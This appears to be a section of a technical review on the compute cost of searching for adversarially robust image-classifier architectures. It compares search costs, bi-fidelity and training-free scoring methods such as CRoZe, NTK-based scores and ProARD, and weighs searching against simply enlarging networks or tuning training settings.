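ARNAS's 52.66% is 23 points below the top of the leaderboard, mainly because of differences in data and size. With about a sixtieth of the parameters, ARNAS scores slightly above the 52.13% that RaWRN-70-16 reached without generated images. Nobody seems to have trained ARNAS or AdvRush on tens of millions of generated images, so it is unclear whether a searched cell would keep its advantage with that much data or lose most of it, as the design rules did in the largest network.

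## What the searches cost and whether cheaper estimates work

Searching for an architecture takes a lot of computation, and so do larger networks and extra training images. Finding a slightly better cell is therefore not enough to justify a search, because the same computation might have improved robustness more if used for a larger network or more images. Several groups have tried to make the computation needed for a search negligible by testing candidates on fewer images or by scoring them before any training.

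### Why adversarial training makes a search expensive

In standard training, each weight update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Adversarial training with PGD-7 takes eight such pairs per update, one for each of the seven PGD steps and one for the weight update itself.

The real ratio can be somewhat lower. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes because it computes one gradient for each layer's input and another for its weights. An attack needs only the input gradients. If the software skips the weight gradients, an attack step takes the compute of two forward passes, and a weight update takes the compute of three. Seven attack steps and one weight update therefore take the compute of 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 forward passes, or about 5.7 times that of a standard update.

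Wu and colleagues built NAS-RobBench-201, the table of adversarially trained cells, by running 350 Nvidia T4 GPUs for about 34 hours per dataset and random seed. The full table took the equivalent of 12 years on a single GPU, an average of about 1.84 GPU hours per training run.

At that rate, a search that trains 150 candidates takes 276 GPU hours, or 11.5 GPU days. Each score in the table is an average over three seeds, so matching that precision would take 34.5 GPU days. Larger networks or longer training would take more time, since these networks are small and trained for only 50 epochs.

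A supernet avoids most of this training, but some remains. For RobNet, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 networks for three epochs each. That total of 3,000 epochs equals 60 full trainings of 50 epochs, or 15 of the 200-epoch trainings they used for their final networks. Choosing the four RobNets took another 218 fine-tunings, or 654 epochs. Most of the fine-tuning went into learning which wiring patterns help, and a researcher who accepted those findings could skip that part.

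Training the supernet takes additional compute. *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (Ha, Kim and Hwang, 2023) reports almost four GPU days on an RTX 3090.

### Reported search costs

Papers usually report a search's compute in GPU days, often without making clear which GPU was used, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Search | GPU days | GPU |
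|---|---|---|
| MSRobNet | about 17 | Titan RTX |
| MORAS-SH | about 5 | Titan RTX |
| RNAS-max (2023) | 4.3 | not stated |
| Wsr-NAS | 4.0 | unclear |
| RobNet, supernet only | almost 4 | RTX 3090 |
| DARTS | 1.0 | unclear |
| RACL | 0.5 | unclear |
| DSRNA | 0.4 | unclear |
| P-DARTS | 0.3 | unclear |
| CRoZe | 0.2 | unclear |
| Score by Feng and colleagues | 0.017 | RTX 2080 Ti |

The first two rows come from *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022), which introduced MORAS-SH. Liu, Cheng and Jin estimate that training one supernet takes two days. MSRobNet needs eight supernets and about a day of searching, for a total of 17 days. The RNAS figure is from Gambella and colleagues. The remaining figures, except RobNet's, are from Feng, Ou and colleagues' *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*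 (2025). They may have copied the older figures from papers that used other hardware.

The GPU time for RobNet's search is the least certain, because Guo and colleagues did not report it. Feng and colleagues put it above 3.3 GPU days, the time Bender and colleagues' supernet method took. But that method used standard training, and training a supernet adversarially on the same hardware would take several times as long. Gambella and colleagues describe RobNet as fine-tuning a ready-made supernet, which conflicts with the RobNet paper.

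The compute a search needs depends largely on whether it generates adversarial examples. RACL and DSRNA don't, and each takes half a GPU day or less. The DSRNA figure is presumably for the Jacobian version, since the certified bound took ten times as long. RNAS-max does generate them and takes 4.3 GPU days, or 0.5 with random noise instead.

None of these figures includes training the final network. At the benchmark's rate, training even one of its small cells for 200 epochs would take over seven GPU hours. Cutting a search from 0.4 GPU days to 0.017 saves about nine GPU hours, not much more than that training would take. Feng and colleagues' description of existing robust searches as "prohibitively expensive" fits training 150 candidates separately, but hardly fits RACL.

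### Testing candidates on fewer images

MORAS-SH saves computation after the supernet has been trained, when an evolutionary search scores thousands of candidate architectures. Its search space, taken from MSRobNet, has four different cell designs with 14 edges each and four possible operations per edge, which gives 4⁵⁶, or about 5 × 10³³, architectures.

The search is "bi-fidelity" because it uses two scores of different quality. The low-fidelity score is a candidate's error on 20% of the 10,000 validation images, and the high-fidelity score is its error on all of them. Both use inherited weights. The attack is FGSM. Liu, Cheng and Jin estimate that it makes evaluation about eight times faster than PGD-7 would.

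A robust accuracy of 55% has a sampling error of about 1.1 points when measured on 2,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. Testing every candidate on the same images removes some of this noise, but the 2,000-image score will still often misrank candidates less than a point apart.

To compensate, MORAS-SH trains a surrogate, a small model that predicts the high-fidelity score from a description of the wiring. It starts with 200 fully tested architectures and gets ten more every 20 generations. The search then minimizes each candidate's low-fidelity clean error, low-fidelity adversarial error, and predicted score from the surrogate. It keeps an architecture unless another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, so a candidate can survive on its measured errors even if the surrogate's prediction is wrongly poor.

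Liu, Cheng and Jin searched for three days with two versions of the surrogate, and eight architectures from each remained after a retest on all the validation images. They adversarially trained all 16, which averaged 85.5% clean accuracy and 52.1% accuracy under PGD-100. Four architectures from a search that used only the low-fidelity score averaged 85.0% and 52.0%, so the surrogate may have slightly improved clean accuracy but made no real difference to robustness.

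The best of the 16 had 52.7% accuracy under PGD-100, close to the 52.9% of MSRobNet-1560, which took over three times as much computation to find. That saving is useful if the MSRobNet search was worth doing, but the ResNet-18 in the same comparison had 51.5%. Liu, Cheng and Jin's paper describes the MORAS-SH networks as "consistently more robust than manually designed networks" on CIFAR-100, but five of the six they tested on it were less robust than that ResNet-18. The results on SVHN were much better, with up to 66.3% against 48.8%.

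Training the finalists probably took more compute than finding them. Sixteen networks were trained for 110 epochs each, or 1,760 epochs in total. The supernet took about two days to train for 400 epochs, so at the same speed the finalists would take almost nine GPU days.

### CRoZe: comparing two untrained copies

A training-free score, also called a zero-cost proxy, rates a network from its random starting weights and a few images. The search can then score an architecture in seconds and train only the one that scores best.

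Ha and colleagues designed CRoZe to find networks that resist both attacks and common corruptions such as blur and noise. CRoZe makes two copies of an untrained network and shifts the weights of the second in the direction that raises its loss. The first copy receives clean images and the second receives perturbed versions of them. CRoZe takes one gradient step on each copy, then compares their feature maps, gradients and updated weights layer by layer. It multiplies the three similarity scores for each layer and adds up the products over all layers.

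CRoZe is based on the idea that a network whose features and gradients barely change under perturbation will learn features that work for both clean and perturbed images. One weakness is that summing the score over layers may favour deeper networks. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, the CRoZe network has 5.5 million parameters, while the DARTS, P-DARTS and RACL networks have 3.3 to 3.6 million.

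In experiments by Ha and colleagues, the CRoZe network reached 48.14% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training. Two general-purpose scores found less robust networks. GradNorm, which measures the size of the gradients, found one with 46.69%, and SynFlow, which measures the strength of the paths through the network, found one with 42.45%. In this search space, a poor choice of score can therefore lower accuracy by nearly six points. But P-DARTS, which does not optimize for robustness, reached 48.52% in the same table, and its search took only 0.1 GPU days more.

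Scoring robustness to corruptions separately may be unnecessary if the final network will be adversarially trained. Wu and colleagues tested their cells on 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. For 14 of them, the ranking of the cells correlated at 0.918 or higher with their ranking under PGD at 8/255. The exception was altered contrast, where the correlation was −0.574.

### The neural tangent kernel

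Several other scores use the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For a network f with weights θ and two images x and x′, it is

$$k(x, x') = \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta}, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle$$

The neural tangent kernel for two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, computed at the random starting weights. A large value means a training step on x also changes the output for x′ a lot. For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the gradient is x itself, so two images with pixel values (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a kernel value of 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network, but researchers compute the kernel for ordinary ones.

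The values for every pair of training images form a matrix. Suppose two networks have these matrices for the same two images:

$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4.9 \\ 4.9 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first network treats the images almost alike. It learns quickly if they belong to the same class and very slowly if they don't. The eigenvalues of its matrix, 9.9 and 0.1, measure these two speeds. Both eigenvalues of the second network's matrix are 5, so it learns equally fast either way. Many scores estimate the smallest eigenvalue because it measures how fast a network learns in the worst case.

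### A theorem for adversarial training

Wu and colleagues extended this theory to networks that minimize a mixture of two losses, with weight 1 − β on the clean loss and β on the adversarial loss. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks as the data grows, their limit on the clean error is

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K_{\text{all}}^{-1}\, y}{N}}, \qquad K_{\text{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\left(\bar K + \bar K^\top\right) + \beta^2 \hat K$$

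L is the number of layers, N is the number of training images, and y is the list of their labels, each 1 or −1. K compares pairs of clean images, K̂ compares pairs of attacked images, and K̄ compares clean images with attacked ones. In the example above, yᵀK₁⁻¹y is 20 if the two images have different labels and 0.2 if they have the same label.

The limit on the robust error uses the same formula, with every clean image replaced by its attacked version and every attacked image replaced by a twice-attacked one. Clean accuracy depends on how the network relates both clean and attacked images, while robust accuracy depends on how it relates attacked and twice-attacked ones. A kernel computed from clean images alone does not appear in the robust limit for any value of β.

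The theorem has serious limits as a guide to architecture search:

- It covers two-class problems and extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot fully explain how real networks succeed.
- The kernels use attacks on the untrained network, while real adversarial training keeps attacking the current one.
- It allows a choice of activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes, but no pooling.
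- It gives only an upper limit on the error, and the network with the lower limit can still have the higher error.

Many scores replace the kernel with its smallest eigenvalue λ, which weakens the bound further. Since yᵀK⁻¹y is at most N/λ, the bound becomes L/√λ, which does not improve with more data unless λ grows.

Even λ is hard to compute for thousands of candidates. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues instead use the Frobenius norm of the kernel matrix, which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. This substitution can reverse the ranking. K₁ has a norm of 9.9 and K₂ has a norm of 7.1, so K₁ looks better even though its smallest eigenvalue is one-fiftieth of K₂'s.

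Scores from attacked images nevertheless correlated better with the benchmark's accuracies than scores from clean images, as the theorem suggests. Kernels built with FGSM generally did better than those built with PGD, so a useful score may be possible without a strong attack.

### Training-free scores on the benchmark

Wu and colleagues also used four training-free methods to choose cells from NAS-RobBench-201. KNAS uses the Frobenius norm of the kernel, which they computed on attacked images. EigenNAS uses the kernel's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. NASI is another kernel-based method, and NASWOT compares which units different images activate.

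| Method | Clean | PGD at 3/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNAS | 76.7% | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | 76.6% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | 76.6% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| NASI | 66.6% | 56.7% | 37.9% |
| Random search over 150 trained cells | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |

Three of the four matched random search at 8/255 without training any candidates. That would save 276 GPU hours, so matching random search is a good result. They were also within about a point of the best cell in the table.

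The comparison does not show which score is best. EigenNAS and NASWOT have identical results on every measure, so both may have led to the same cell. KNAS leads by only 0.1 points, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. NASI's failure also means that researchers need a way to know in advance which score to trust.

### A score that needs no attack

Feng and colleagues wanted a score for robustness that does not generate adversarial examples. Theirs is

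$$R = -\exp(\bar k\, t)\left\|\frac{l(x+hz^*) - l(x)}{h}\right\|_2$$

where k̄ is the average kernel value over pairs of clean images and t stands for training time. The second factor is the curvature estimate from AdvRush, the search for networks with a smooth loss. A high score requires low curvature and a small kernel.

Both factors are questionable. AdvRush is designed to measure curvature only after 50 epochs, but Feng and colleagues measure it before any training. They defend this estimate by reporting an alignment of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature, which rises to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, but both values come from trained networks.

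The kernel factor is stranger, because KNAS gives higher scores to networks with a large kernel and this score does the opposite. Feng and colleagues argue that a larger kernel is associated with higher clean accuracy but lower adversarial accuracy. Any such effect must be small in NAS-RobBench-201, where the two accuracies have a rank correlation of 0.985. If a score correlated positively with one and equally negatively with the other, neither correlation could be stronger than about 0.09. The argument could still hold for networks with standard training, whose clean and PGD rankings agree much less.

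Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS space, scored each in about 1.5 seconds and kept the one with the best score, a network with 3.4 million parameters. After adversarial training, it had 85.60% clean accuracy and 49.97% under AutoAttack, about 1.4 points above RACL and RobNet-free in the same table.

That table leaves out ARNAS, which has 52.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, although all three of its authors also worked on this score. ARNAS uses over twice as many operations. The table also has no random baseline. Fully training a few of the other 999 architectures would have shown how much the score contributed.

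In *TRNAS*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed another such score, the R-Score, which draws on a theory of linear activation in networks.

### One training run for many networks

ProARD, by Mousavi and colleagues, trains one supernet whose sub-networks can all be used without retraining. A company that needs robust classifiers for phones, cameras and servers, each with its own limit on computation, could take them all from that supernet instead of training each one separately.

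It relies on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's output on the clean image. The student then learns to match that teacher output on both the clean and the attacked image.

Training has four stages:

1. Adversarially train the largest network for 300 epochs, to serve as the teacher.
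2. For 120 epochs, train randomly chosen students that differ only in width.
3. For another 120 epochs, vary depth as well.
4. For a final 120 epochs, also vary the number of channels inside each block.

The students share weights with the teacher throughout. This gradual method improved the best students' clean accuracy by 13 points and their robust accuracy by 14, compared with sampling students of every size from the start.

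Mousavi and colleagues measured the accuracies of 2,000 students and trained a small model to predict the rest, with a typical error of about 0.7 points. They then ran an evolutionary search that used the predictions to pick the best student for a given device within a limit on operations.

On CIFAR-10, the chosen ResNet-style student had 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD-20. A ResNet-50 trained separately with RSLAD, the distillation method that ProARD builds on, had 86.0% and 52.6%. On CIFAR-100, the ProARD student had higher clean accuracy (60.1% against 55.3%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (25.9% against 26.5%). There are no AutoAttack results.

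ProARD's headline 60-fold saving in training compute is for 50 devices, not a single network. Even so, the number is hard to explain. If training 50 networks separately takes 60 times as much compute as ProARD, then ProARD takes less compute than training just one of them, even though it trains for 660 epochs in total. The comparison may count training a new teacher for every device, although one teacher could serve all 50.

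On a more cautious estimate, in which each separate network takes 300 epochs, training ProARD still takes less computation than training one network per device once there are three or more devices. Measuring 2,000 students under PGD-20 adds roughly another 700 epochs' worth of computation if each test uses 10,000 images, which raises that threshold to five devices. For 50 devices, ProARD would need about one-eleventh of the computation, including these measurements.

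### Spending the computation elsewhere

Nobody seems to have compared a robust search with a plain larger network using the same total computation, though existing experiments give some idea of the likely result.

Enlarging a small network is a worthwhile use of computation. In the WRN-34-R family of hand-designed networks, going from an eighth of the full width to a quarter raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 3.2 points and took about four times as much computation. If the smaller network takes one GPU day to train, the larger one takes about three more. Those extra days are less than the reported GPU time for the Wsr-NAS search, and the accuracy gain is larger than most differences between searched networks.

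The returns then fall off quickly. The full-width network needs another 16-fold increase in computation and gains only 1.3 more points. Gambella and colleagues say WideResNet-28-10 improves robust accuracy by 5% over ResNet-18 with about three times the parameters, but the gain is only 1.8 points under PGD-100 in the RobNet results they cite.

A larger network also uses more compute every time it runs, while the search is done only once. For a classifier that must run on a small device, a larger network may not be an option, and a better cell could justify several GPU days of searching.

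Training longer on the same images risks robust overfitting, so it is a poor alternative unless the researcher also adds generated images.

Trying a few training settings is probably the best first use of limited computation. Differences in these settings are probably the main reason two groups' ResNet-18s differed by 6.3 points under PGD-20. Training a ResNet-18 with five different weight decays would take less computation than the 150-candidate search, and might improve robustness more than any of these searches has over a well-trained baseline.
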